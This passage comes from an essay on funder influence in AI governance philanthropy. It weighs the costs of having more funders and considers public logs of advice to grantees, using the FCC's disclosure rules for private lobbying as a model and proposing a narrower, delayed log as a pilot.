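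With more funders, groups must write more applications and reports, and each funder may assume that another has checked the accounts. Less informed donors will sometimes sustain weak groups, as a funder with a strong strategy may object, but they could also sustain a good group that the main funder has misjudged. Having more funders is also the hardest safeguard for Coefficient to provide by itself, though it can encourage other donors to give and limit its own share of a group's budget.

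### Public logs of advice

The most direct way to make informal influence visible would be for funders to log each substantial suggestion they make to a grantee, with the date, the subject and whether the grantee followed it. For many of its pending decisions, the US Federal Communications Commission similarly requires people who lobby it privately to file a public summary, normally within two business days. The regulator can still hear frank arguments, and opponents can find out what they were.

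Grantmakers have good reasons to object to logging their advice. A log could reveal a staff problem or an unannounced project, and keeping it would take time from a workforce that is already short of time. Political opponents could quote a harmless remark as proof that the funder controls a group. Officers might hold back advice, including good advice, or give it in unrecorded chats. Coefficient already leaves some grants out of its databases for safety reasons, and the same concern would apply to conversations about those grants.

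A narrower log would avoid much of this. It could cover only suggestions to change a research question, cut a finding or hire a particular person, and the funder could publish it two years later. Nobody in AI governance appears to have tried this, so its effect on candour is unknown. A funder could test it with ten willing grantees and ask both sides afterwards what they had stopped saying.
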